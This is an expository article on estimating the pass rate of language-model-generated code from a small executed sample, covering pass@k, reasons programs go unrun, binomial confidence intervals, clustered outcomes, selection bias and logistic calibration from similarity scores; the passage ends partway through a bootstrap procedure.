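# Estimating the pass rate of model-generated code when only a few dozen programs can be run

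## What a pass rate is and why some generated programs are never run

Large language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Many of these programs look right but are wrong, so researchers and software teams usually judge them by running them against tests. Each test gives the program an input and compares its output with the expected answer. A program *passes* if it runs and satisfies every test in its test suite, so one that satisfies nine tests out of ten fails. The *pass rate* of a batch is the share of its programs that pass, or would pass if someone ran them.

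Running generated programs often takes more resources than generating them. A model can write several hundred programs in an afternoon, while the people evaluating it may have the tests, machines or time to run only a few dozen. They know the outcome for this *executed sample* and have to infer it for the *unexecuted programs*. A confidence interval indicates how far the pass rate in a small sample may lie from the true rate. A curve fitted on the executed programs can predict the pass rate of the rest from a measure of quality that is easier to obtain, such as resemblance to a known correct solution.

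### Pass rate and pass@k

Published results often come in the form of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs written for a task passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the measure its usual formula when they introduced OpenAI's Codex model. They wrote 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, had the model generate n programs per problem, and counted the number c that passed. For one problem the estimate is

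pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, drawn without replacement from the n, all fail. The reported figure is the average over problems.

Suppose a model writes n = 5 programs for a task and c = 2 of them pass. Of the C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of programs, C(3, 2) = 3 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. With k = 1, the same calculation gives c/n, here 2/5. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.64 for k = 2, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

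The pass rate can change a good deal with k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. But reaching the larger figure requires running all hundred programs and picking one that passes, which an evaluator limited to a few dozen runs cannot do. From here on, "pass rate" means pass@1, the chance that a single generated program passes.

A pass rate depends on which attempts are counted in the denominator. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark at Meta in which a coding agent (a language model that edits a codebase by itself) attempted 579 tasks. They dropped the attempts in which the agent produced an empty patch, which changes no code, and kept 417. Of these, 353 passed, which is 85% of the attempts they kept and 61% of all attempts. Dropping the empty patches did no harm there, because the purpose was to train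 an automatic judge and an empty patch contains nothing to judge. But 85% would badly overstate how often the agent succeeds.

### Why programs go unexecuted

The simplest reason a generated program is never run is that no test exists for it. According to Shahidi and colleagues, most of what coding agents now produce cannot be verified by a test, because it consists of refactoring, performance improvements, clean-ups and open-ended fixes. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) note in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* that a team that wants to try out agents on its own past work does not know in advance whether a given task has tests, whether those tests cover the change, or what it will cost to build a working environment for each codebase.

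Even when tests exist, a program may not run because it lacks a package it depends on. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, measured how often agents list the required packages correctly. They had three agents write 100 projects each, then tried to run every project on a clean machine with only the packages the agent had named. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered. Another 14 ran but needed outside services such as databases to be fully functional. The share that ran was 89.2% for Python and 44.0% for Java.

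Many of the remaining projects, however, have known outcomes. Vangala and colleagues attribute only 10.5% of the failures to missing packages and most of the others to faults in the code itself, such as malformed syntax and wrong file paths. A program with a syntax error has failed, so its outcome is known. The outcome is unknown only when the evaluator could not supply the environment the program needs.

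Environments do break for reasons unrelated to the generated code. *HerAgent* (2026), a study of agents that set up software environments, classifies set-up failures on existing projects such as pandas and Deno by cause. Incomplete dependencies account for 45.6% of these failures and package conflicts for 17.5%. Deno, for example, requires a feature that an older version of the Rust build tool does not support.

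Other programs need special equipment or paid software. Mudur, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *FEABench*, asked models to write code that operates COMSOL Multiphysics, a licensed engineering simulation package. Running that code requires a copy of the package. They verified by hand 15 problems with a checkable numerical answer, but another 200 problems, taken from tutorials, have no single answer to check even when the code runs. Embedded software, the code inside cars and household devices, is similar. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RealEmbedBench*, left out application areas that rely heavily on proprietary software. In the remaining areas, they ran tests on 610 tasks that translate code between operating systems, but scored 1,426 code-generation tasks by similarity to a reference.

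Some programs may go unrun because running them would take too much time or too many resources, even when nothing needed to run them is missing. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, ran the code that models generated for a set of small, self-contained programming tasks. For a second set of tasks, which asked for the next line of code in a large codebase, they measured textual similarity instead, because building each complete system would have limited the scale of the study. Deploying cloud infrastructure even once is slow and takes resources, so the tests in *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) inspect the configuration that the code produces without deploying anything.

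Finally, generated code can do damage. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept programs from altering the host machine or sending data out of it. For programs that call web services, *SCCGBench* (2026) replaces the real network libraries with fake ones, which record the request and return a placeholder reply. This avoids using real networks and credentials, but a program that sends the right request to the right address can pass even if it would mishandle a real service's reply.

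### How the executed sample came about

An evaluator with 40 outcomes needs to know why those 40 programs were run and the others were not. In a *random sample*, programs are chosen purely by chance, and every program in the batch is equally likely to be chosen. Any difference between the executed and unexecuted programs is then due to chance, and statistical methods can quantify how large it is likely to be.

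In a *convenience sample*, the evaluator runs whichever programs are easiest to run, such as short ones or those that came with tests. The others could also be run, so the evaluator can fix the problem by drawing a new sample at random. In a *restricted sample*, some programs cannot be run with the means available. Drawing again at random does not fix this, because the new sample can still include only runnable programs. Such restrictions are common. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, ran the tests for each task five times and discarded tasks with an incomplete set-up or with results that varied between runs. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a pass rate measured on it describes only tasks whose environments build and give consistent results.

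Testing only the projects that run without help can skew the mix of languages in the sample. In Vangala and colleagues' study, Java made up 25% of all projects but only 16% of those that ran as delivered, while Python's share rose from 40% to 52%.

### Which pass rate, and how sure

The pass rate an evaluator wants also depends on the decision. A team deciding whether to use these 400 programs wants the pass rate of this batch, while a team deciding whether to adopt the model wants its pass rate on future tasks of the same kind.

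The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made much the same distinction for AI benchmarks in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are themselves a selection from that population. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. If an evaluator runs every program in a finished batch and the tests are reliable, no uncertainty remains about that batch's pass rate, but the next batch's pass rate is still uncertain.

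A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the sample that is meant to contain the true value. The stated level, usually 95%, is how often the procedure should produce an interval that does so over many samples. If a thousand evaluators each drew their own random 40 programs from the same batch and computed a 95% interval, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true pass rate. The share that actually do is the *coverage*, and with small samples some common formulas have coverage below the stated level. Coverage also depends on random sampling. With a convenience sample, running more programs of the same kind narrows the interval around what may be the wrong number.

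### Scores that need no execution

To infer anything about individual unexecuted programs, the evaluator needs a *score*, a number available for every program without running it. The oldest scores count shared text. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, measures how many short runs of consecutive words or symbols in the generated text also occur in a reference solution, and penalizes output that is too short. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) added two comparisons specific to programs, one of grammatical structure and one of data flow, meaning which values feed into which variables.

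Wrong answers can get credit for this kind of overlap. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) cites a task that asks for three strings to be joined. One model's answer instead builds a set from the wrong letters, but it still receives a BLEU score of 48 out of 100.

Embedding similarity is meant to compare more than the wording of two programs. In *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023), a neural network converts each symbol of the generated program and of the reference into a list of numbers that reflects its context. The method then matches each symbol to its closest counterpart in the other program and averages the similarities. In the paper's example, the reference returns the position of an object in a list. BLEU gives a wrong program that only reports whether the object is there a higher score than a correct program with a differently written loop, while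 CodeBERTScore ranks the correct program higher. Both kinds of measure still require a reference solution.

A model judge is a language model that reads the task and the program and gives a rating, so the program doesn't have to be run. Gerek and colleagues use a more elaborate version. An agent first explores the codebase and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A second model then marks which criteria a patch meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. The median cost is about 25 cents per task for the list and about half a cent for each judgement.

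None of these numbers is a probability of passing. Gerek and colleagues state that a score of 0.8 means a patch meets an estimated 80% of the weighted requirements, and that scores are not comparable between tasks with different lists of requirements. The lack of comparability is a problem for anyone who wants to fit one curve across many tasks. Zhou and colleagues care more about how a score ranks programs than about its absolute value. Estimating a pass rate from these scores therefore requires a further step that relates them to actual outcomes.

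### The procedure and a batch of 400 programs

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run a sample of the programs and record which ones pass.
2. Put a confidence interval on the pass rate of that sample.
3. Fit a *calibration curve* on the executed programs, a function that takes a score and returns a probability of passing. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1.
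4. Apply the curve to the score of every unexecuted program and average the resulting probabilities.

No paper appears to set out all four steps and validate them on generated code, so the evidence for the procedure has to come from studies of its parts. Two recent works come close. Shahidi and colleagues tune a model judge on changes that have tests, and suggest that it can then score similar changes without tests. *EET* (2026), which proposes stopping coding agents early, groups patches by a model's stated confidence and compares the groups with test results. Patches with confidence above 90 out of 100 passed between 63.6% and 92.6% of the time, depending on the agent and model, so the same confidence range can correspond to quite different pass rates.

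The calculations in later sections use an invented example. A model has written 400 programs, and an evaluator has run 40 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, every program has a similarity score of either 0.4 or 0.8.

| Score | Executed | Passed | Not executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 216 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 144 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 360 |

To keep the example simple, the share of executed programs that passed equals the score in each row. Real scores seldom match this closely.

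Of the 40 executed programs, 28 passed. Thirty of the 40, or three quarters, score 0.8, compared with two fifths of the programs that were not run. A random draw of 40 from this batch would include about 17 such high-scoring programs on average and would hardly ever include 30, so something other than chance must have determined which programs were run. Perhaps programs that resemble the reference solution also use the same packages, and so ran in the environment the evaluator already had.

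## Confidence intervals from a few dozen executed programs

The standard formulas for a confidence interval on a pass rate all assume a random sample. We can tell from the scores in the example that the 40 executed programs were not a random sample, but we first work out what 28 passes in 40 would mean if they were.

Suppose the true pass rate is p and the evaluator draws n programs independently. The number of passes, X, then follows a binomial distribution:

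P(X = x) = C(n, x) p^x (1 − p)^(n − x)

The observed rate p̂ = X/n varies around p from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), called the standard error. The standard error depends on p, which the evaluator does not know, and the usual intervals differ mainly in how they handle the unknown p.

### The normal approximation and the bootstrap

The textbook interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, puts p̂ in place of p in the standard error and treats the binomial distribution as a bell curve:

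p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

In a bell curve, 95% of the area lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. With p̂ = 0.7 and n = 40, the standard error is 0.072 and the 95% interval runs from 0.558 to 0.842.

The Wald interval can be inaccurate even when a sample meets the usual conditions for using it. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) lists the conditions given in 11 popular textbooks, such as at least 5 (or 10) expected successes and at least 5 (or 10) expected failures. A sample of 40 programs with a true pass rate of 0.5 meets that condition, with 20 of each, yet the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time. The limits can also fall below 0 or above 1. With 38 passes in 40, the upper limit is 1.02.

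The percentile bootstrap computes an interval by resampling the observed outcomes instead of applying a formula. Efron (1979) introduced the bootstrap in *Bootstrap Methods* as a general way to estimate how a statistic varies from sample to sample, using only the observed data. For a pass rate, the evaluator draws 40 outcomes with replacement from the 40 observed, computes the pass rate of this resample, and repeats this thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled rates are the limits of the 95% interval.

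For pass/fail data, however, resampling is unnecessary. The observed outcomes are 28 passes and 12 failures, so each draw is independently a pass with probability 0.7. The number of passes in a resample is therefore binomial with n = 40 and p = 0.7. Its percentiles, available from a table, are 22 and 33 passes, which give an interval of 0.55 to 0.825. Ten thousand resamples would only approximate these values, with some random error.

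The resampled rates also have a standard deviation of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is the Wald standard error. The bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it still uses p̂ in place of p. Like the Wald formula, it uses only the number of passes and the sample size, so it adds no information.

### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta-posterior intervals

The other approach is to look for every value of p under which 28 passes would be an unsurprising result. Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, kept the bell curve but left the unknown p in the standard error. The interval contains every p that satisfies

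|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n)

with z = 1.96. Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic inequality:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0

For the example this is 43.84p² − 59.84p + 19.6 ≤ 0, and its two roots are 0.546 and 0.819. In general the limits are

(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

Since z² is close to 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the pass rate after adding two passes and two failures to the data, here 0.68. The Agresti–Coull interval simplifies this by applying the Wald formula to those adjusted counts, which gives 0.544 to 0.819.

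Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, also calculated limits without using the bell curve. Their lower limit is the value of p at which 28 or more passes would occur with probability 2.5%, and their upper limit is the value at which 28 or fewer would occur with the same probability. Software finds both as quantiles of Beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(X, n − X + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(X + 1, n − X). In the example, the limits are 0.535 and 0.834.

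This interval is "exact" in the sense that its coverage never falls below the stated level. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. The guarantee makes the interval wider. Because the number of passes is a whole number, coverage cannot equal 95% at every p, so keeping it from ever falling below 95% means it must usually be higher. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" unless someone needs the guarantee.

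A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the evaluator believes about the pass rate p before seeing any outcomes. If the prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after X passes and n − X failures the distribution of p is Beta(1 + X, 1 + n − X). For 28 passes and 12 failures this is Beta(29, 13), and its central 95% runs from 0.545 to 0.819. Given the prior, p lies in this range with probability 95%. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. The Jeffreys interval adds half a pass and half a failure instead of one of each, and gives about 0.55 to 0.82.

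| Method | 28 of 40 pass | 40 of 40 pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.558–0.842 | 1–1 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.550–0.825 | 1–1 |
| Wilson | 0.546–0.819 | 0.912–1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.535–0.834 | 0.912–1 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.545–0.819 | 0.914–0.999 |

With 28 passes in 40 programs, the choice of interval method hardly matters. The limits differ between methods by about 0.025, or one program in 40, while every interval is more than 0.27 wide. An evaluator who wants a much narrower interval has to run more programs, about four times as many to halve the width.

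The methods differ more in smaller samples. For 3 successes in 10, Park and Leemis list a Wald interval of 0.016 to 0.584, a Wilson interval of 0.108 to 0.603 and a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.067 to 0.652. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta later found in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002) that the Agresti–Coull interval is always the longest of those they compared. Wilson is probably the best default for a single pass rate, since it has a closed formula and needs no prior.

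### When every program passes or none does

The methods differ more when all 40 of 40 programs pass. With p̂ = 1, the Wald standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1. The bootstrap interval does the same, because every resample contains only passes. Taken literally, both intervals exclude a true pass rate of even 99.9%.

The other methods give a usable lower limit when all 40 programs pass. The Wilson limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 40/43.84 = 0.912. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the pass rate p at which 40 passes in a row have probability 2.5%, and solving p^40 = 0.025 also gives 0.912. By symmetry, when no program passes, both intervals run from 0 to 0.088.

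When all 30 of 30 programs pass, the central 95% Bayesian interval under a uniform prior ends at 0.999, so it excludes a perfect pass rate even though no program has failed. The Jeffreys interval's lower limit is too high when every program passes, and Brown and colleagues replace it with the Clopper–Pearson limit. For 30 passes in 30, this lowers it from 0.920 to 0.884.

Collapsed intervals do turn up with real data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed error bars for language models on a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15. On both, some of the Wald intervals shrank to nothing and others extended beyond 0 or 1. (The CLT of the title is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve in large samples.)

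In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) compared ways of choosing one program from 50 candidates for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, a version of Chen and colleagues' benchmark with many more tests. With Gemini 3.1 Pro at its lowest thinking level, two of the methods each solved 98.78% of the problems. From 10,000 resamples of the problems, Jiang and colleagues report a difference between them of 0.00 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.00 to +0.00.

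The interval collapsed because both methods solved the same 162 problems, so every resample gives a difference of exactly zero. Equal scores alone would not have this effect. The two methods also tied with another Gemini model, at 96.34%, but they solved partly different problems, and the interval runs from −1.83 to +1.83 points. A Clopper–Pearson limit is more informative for the first result. With no disagreements in 164 problems, the two methods could still disagree on up to about 2.2% of similar problems. This is consistent with the paper's conclusion that the methods are statistically indistinguishable, but the data cannot establish that they are identical.

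Several other rows in the same table have an interval from −1.83 to exactly 0. In those rows, the two methods differ on only one problem, which appears between zero and three times in most resamples. The method that did worse on that problem cannot come out ahead in any resample, because it did not do better on any other problem.

### A batch of fixed size

All of these formulas treat the programs as draws from an unlimited supply, which is reasonable for estimating the pass rate on future tasks. The interval for the pass rate of this batch of 400 can be somewhat narrower, because the evaluator already knows a tenth of the outcomes.

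Let P be the pass rate of a batch of N programs, and let σ² = P(1 − P) be the variance of one draw. Draws without replacement are slightly negatively related, since each pass the evaluator draws leaves fewer passes in the batch. Write c for the covariance between any two draws. Running all N programs would give the same total every time, so the variance of that total must be zero:

Nσ² + N(N − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −σ²/(N − 1)

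The variance of the observed rate from n draws is then

(nσ² + n(n − 1)c)/n² = (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The *finite-population correction* therefore multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). For 40 programs out of 400, this factor is √(360/399), or about 0.95, and the Wald interval narrows from 0.558–0.842 to 0.565–0.835. For the Wilson interval, the evaluator can replace n with n(N − 1)/(N − n), here 44.3, and get 0.554–0.814. If n equals N, the factor is zero because running the whole batch leaves no sampling error.

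When all 40 programs pass, the estimated standard error is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any factor, but direct counting still gives a lower limit. If the batch of 400 contained 33 failures, a random draw of 40 would miss all of them with probability 2.6%. With 34 failures, the probability falls to 2.4%. The Clopper–Pearson criterion allows 2.5% at each end, so the 360 unexecuted programs could include up to 33 failures, and the lower limit for the batch's pass rate is 367/400, or about 0.918.

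### Several programs for the same task

Evaluators often have a model write several programs for each task. These programs tend to pass or fail together because they share the task's difficulty, so five programs for one task provide less information about the pass rate than five programs for different tasks. Whether this affects the interval depends on how the evaluator chose which programs to run. If the evaluator draws 40 individual programs at random from the batch, the formulas above remain valid for the batch's pass rate. But it is often less work to pick eight tasks, set up their tests and run all five programs for each. In that case the evaluator has sampled clusters, with each task forming one cluster.

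The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a task are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, so it is 0 if programs for one task are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always share the same outcome. The sum of k outcomes from one task has a variance of kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ², where σ² = p(1 − p). For independently drawn tasks of equal size, the observed rate therefore has the variance

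(p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the last factor is 3, so 40 programs give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a rate of 0.7 and an effective sample of 13.3 runs from 0.434 to 0.877, about 60% wider than the interval for 40 independent programs.

For a fixed number of runs, the formula gives a narrower interval with one program for each of 40 tasks than with five programs for each of eight. If the number of tasks is fixed instead, running more programs per task narrows the interval only to a limit. Engineers at Indeed, the job-search company, give the width with k runs per input as √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k) times the width with one run. At ρ = 0.5, five programs per task reduce the width to 77% of its single-program value, and adding more cannot reduce it below √0.5, or 71%.

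The value of ρ varies so much that an evaluator has to estimate it. Indeed tested five small language models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and biology, running each question five times with two styles of prompt. Estimates of ρ for the difference in correctness between the two styles ranged from about 0 to 0.89. These values are not for code, but they show that a single default value would be unreliable.

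A *clustered standard error* estimates the similarity of outcomes within a task directly from the data. It starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of outcomes within a task. Suppose the eight tasks had 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1 passes, again 28 in total. The mean is 3.5 passes per task, and the squared differences from it add up to 24. With tasks of equal size, the clustered standard error is √24/40 = 0.122, compared with 0.072 without the adjustment.

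The *cluster bootstrap* arrives at the same spread by resampling whole tasks:

1. Draw eight tasks at random, with replacement, from the eight observed ones.
2. Include all five outcomes of each task drawn, and include them twice if the task comes up twice.
3. Compute the pass rate of the 40 resulting outcomes.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For the eight tasks above, resampling tasks gives an interval of 0.45 to 0.925, compared with 0.55 to 0.825 from resampling individual programs. Resampling tasks takes account of how the passes are distributed over tasks, which the total of 28 passes leaves out.

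Variations on this procedure can easily go wrong. Indeed found that resampling programs again within each chosen task roughly double-counts the variation within tasks and makes the interval too wide. Reducing each task to its majority outcome changes the quantity being estimated. For example, if every program has an independent 70% chance of passing, at least two out of three programs pass 78% of the time.

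Eight tasks are also very few to resample. The statisticians Field and Welsh found in 2007 that the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimates the variance when there are few clusters. Part of the reason is that the bootstrap measures the spread of the eight task results around their own average, which is always closer to them than the true rate is. On average, it therefore recovers only 7/8 of the variance. The bootstrap percentiles also don't account for the uncertainty in that variance estimate. A t distribution, the usual adjustment for small samples, would replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.36 for eight tasks. If every program passes on all eight tasks, the cluster bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point, as the ordinary bootstrap interval does.

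Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model for clusters. Each task has its own pass rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate p, and a second parameter d controls how widely the task rates spread. In this model ρ equals 1/(1 + d). They draw many pairs of p and d from the priors, weight each pair by how well it predicts the observed number of passes per task, and take the interval from the weighted values of p. The interval is sensible even when every program passes, but with only eight tasks, the prior on d considerably affects its width.

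### Where the bootstrap is useful

The bootstrap is more useful for quantities that have no simple formula. Efron's original examples included ratios and regression parameters. An evaluator might want the number of passes per dollar, or the pass rate among programs that compile, where the denominator also changes from sample to sample. The bootstrap is even more useful for a calibration curve, because it can refit the curve on every resample and include the fit's uncertainty in the final estimate.

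Confidence intervals are also commonly used to compare two models on the same tasks. Suppose that, out of 40 tasks, both models pass 22, only the first passes 6, only the second passes 2, and neither passes 10. The first model leads by 28 to 24, or 10 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent samples gives the difference a standard error of 10.6 percentage points. Computing it from the task-by-task differences gives 6.9 points, because the difficulty of each task affects both models and largely cancels out. A bootstrap keeps this reduction if it resamples tasks with both models' outcomes together. With only eight disagreements, its interval can still be too narrow, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model of the paired outcomes.

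A refinement called BCa, for "bias-corrected and accelerated", changes which percentiles the evaluator reads off. In place of the 2.5th percentile, the lower limit uses the percentile

Φ(b + (b − 1.96)/(1 − a(b − 1.96)))

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. The upper limit uses the same expression with +1.96. The bias term b reflects how far the share of resampled estimates below the observed one departs from a half. The acceleration a measures how the standard error changes with the true value, and the evaluator usually estimates it by leaving out one observation, or one whole task, at a time. If both are zero, the formula returns the ordinary 2.5th percentile.

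Indeed found that BCa made no measurable difference for plain accuracy and a small, consistent improvement for Cohen's kappa, a skewed measure of agreement. BCa's two corrections are estimated from the same small sample as the pass rate, so they are least reliable when skewness is the biggest problem. If all 40 of 40 programs pass, the corrections cannot help, because every resampled pass rate is 1.

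### The case for normal-approximation error bars

Many evaluations of language models report no error bars. In the influential 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller argued for simple ones, recommending intervals from the normal approximation, with clustered standard errors where questions come in groups. According to Indeed's account, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. A single formula is easy to check and report, and it helps in planning how many questions and runs an evaluation needs.

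Bowyer and colleagues accept the approach for benchmarks with thousands of questions but reject it for those with fewer than a few hundred, where it usually makes the error bars too narrow. They argue that even if the approximation is fine when its assumptions hold, nobody can easily tell in advance whether a sample is large enough. They add that Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals are just as easy to compute and perform no worse in large samples.

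Indeed takes a third position and prefers the bootstrap, mostly because the same procedure works for every metric. In its own simulations, the cluster bootstrap and the normal approximation performed about equally well on plain accuracy. With 200 inputs and five runs each, the average interval was 0.0592 wide for the cluster bootstrap and 0.0594 for the normal approximation.

For an evaluator with a few dozen outcomes, the objection seems right. Miller's advice and Indeed's both suit samples in the hundreds. At 40 programs, the normal approximation and the bootstrap share a weakness at pass rates near 0% and 100%, and strong coding models often score close to 100%. However, Miller's point about clusters holds at any sample size. Treating 40 programs from eight tasks as independent and applying the Wilson formula is a worse mistake than applying the Wald formula to 40 independent programs.

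### Samples not drawn at random

None of these methods can correct for how the programs were chosen. Clopper and Pearson state their result for "a random sample", and Indeed lists random inputs as its first assumption. For a hand-picked test set, Indeed advises reading the interval as a measure of how much the result depends on the particular items included, not as a statement about a wider population.

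A modest imbalance can put the true rate outside every interval in the table. Suppose a program that would pass is r times as likely to end up in the executed sample as one that would fail. On average, the odds of passing are then r times as high in the sample as in the batch. If r is 2.5, an observed rate of 70% corresponds to a true rate of about 48%, well below the lowest limit of 0.535. The evaluator cannot estimate r from the 40 outcomes alone, because they contain no information about the unexecuted programs, which the scores do cover.

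## Fitting a curve from similarity score to probability of passing

A calibration curve fitted to the 40 executed programs can estimate the pass rate of the other 360 from their similarity scores, provided that programs with the same score pass equally often in both groups.

### The model and its two fitting equations

The logistic curve gives a program with score s the probability

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bs)))

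The slope b controls how steeply the probability rises with the score, and the intercept a moves the curve to the left or right. The same formula can be written as

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bs

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of passing, which is 0 when the probability is one half. On this scale, the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line.

Let y be 1 for an executed program that passed and 0 for one that failed. For independent outcomes, the logarithm of the probability of everything the evaluator observed is

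ℓ(a, b) = Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over the executed programs. Maximum likelihood chooses the a and b that make this as large as possible. Inserting the formula for p turns each term into y(a + bs) − log(1 + e^(a + bs)). Its derivative is y − p with respect to a, and s(y − p) with respect to b. At the maximum both sums of derivatives are zero:

Σ (y − p) = 0

Σ s(y − p) = 0

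These equations usually have no closed-form solution, so software solves them by successive approximation. Lin, Lin and Weng prove in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

The first equation makes the fitted probabilities of the executed programs add up to the number that passed. In the example, they add up to 28, an average of 0.70. This agreement is not evidence that the curve works, because it holds for any score, including random numbers. The equations also use only the executed programs, so the curve would be the same even if all 360 unexecuted programs were broken.

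### The curve for the batch of 400

Only two scores occur in the example, so the equations reduce to

10(0.4 − p(0.4)) + 30(0.8 − p(0.8)) = 0

0.4 × 10(0.4 − p(0.4)) + 0.8 × 30(0.8 − p(0.8)) = 0

The only solution is p(0.4) = 0.4 and p(0.8) = 0.8, the observed pass rates of the two groups. Their log-odds are −0.405 and 1.386, which gives

b = (1.386 + 0.405)/(0.8 − 0.4) ≈ 4.48

a = −0.405 − 4.48 × 0.4 ≈ −2.20

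This curve makes the 40 outcomes about 15 times as probable as a flat line at 0.70 does. It matches the pass rate of both groups exactly because two parameters are enough to pass through any two points. With many different scores, the curve can't match the pass rate at each one, and the assumed S shape affects the predictions.

Of the 360 unexecuted programs, 216 score 0.4 and 144 score 0.8. The curve predicts that 216 × 0.4 + 144 × 0.8 = 201.6 of them will pass, a rate of 0.56. Adding the 28 known passes gives 229.6 out of 400, or 0.574 for the whole batch. This is well below the 0.70 in the executed sample, because that sample has a larger share of high-scoring programs.

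### How uncertain the prediction is

Suppose first that the curve were exactly right. The 360 unexecuted programs would still not pass at a rate of exactly 0.56, because each one passes or fails by chance. The variance of their pass rate is

(216 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 144 × 0.8 × 0.2)/360² = 0.00058

and the standard error is 0.024. This figure is far too small, because the curve rests on only 40 outcomes. The rate of 0.4 comes from ten programs and the rate of 0.8 from thirty. Weighted by the 60% and 40% of unexecuted programs to which they apply, these two estimates contribute a variance of

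0.6² × (0.4 × 0.6)/10 + 0.4² × (0.8 × 0.2)/30 = 0.00949

Uncertainty in the fitted curve therefore contributes a standard error of 0.097, four times the 0.024 from chance outcomes. Adding the two variances gives a total standard error of 0.100. The 95% interval for the pass rate of the unexecuted programs runs from about 0.36 to 0.76. For the whole batch, where 40 outcomes are already known, it runs from 0.40 to 0.75.

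With more than two score levels, the variance from fitting the curve is gᵀH⁻¹g. Let s be a program's similarity score and p its fitted probability of passing. Then H is the sum over executed programs of p(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (1, s) and (s, s²), and g is the average over unexecuted programs of p(1 − p) times the vector (1, s).

The batch interval is wider than the Wilson interval for the executed sample, which ran from 0.546 to 0.819. It also contains 0.70, but this does not show that the adjustment is noise, because both estimates use the same 40 outcomes. The gap between 0.70 and 0.56 is 0.35 times the difference between the two group rates. The standard error of the gap is about 0.060, so the gap is about 2.3 standard errors.

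About 86% of the estimate's variance comes from the ten low-scoring programs. If the group rates stayed the same, running ten more low-scoring programs would reduce the standard error from 0.100 to about 0.075. Running ten more high-scoring programs instead would leave it at about 0.10.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) split the variance in the same way, into evaluation and calibration parts. They fitted curves that predict a stronger model's ratings of chatbot answers from a model judge's ratings. When 5% of the answers had ratings from the stronger model, calibration accounted for more than half of the total variance. In the 400-program example, where a tenth of the programs have outcomes, calibration accounts for 94%.

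### A bootstrap that refits the curve

The bootstrap can include both sources of error without a variance formula:

1. Draw 40 executed programs with replacement, keeping each score together with its outcome.
2. Fit a new logistic curve to these 40 programs.
3. Use the new curve to compute a probability of passing for each of the 360 unexecuted programs.
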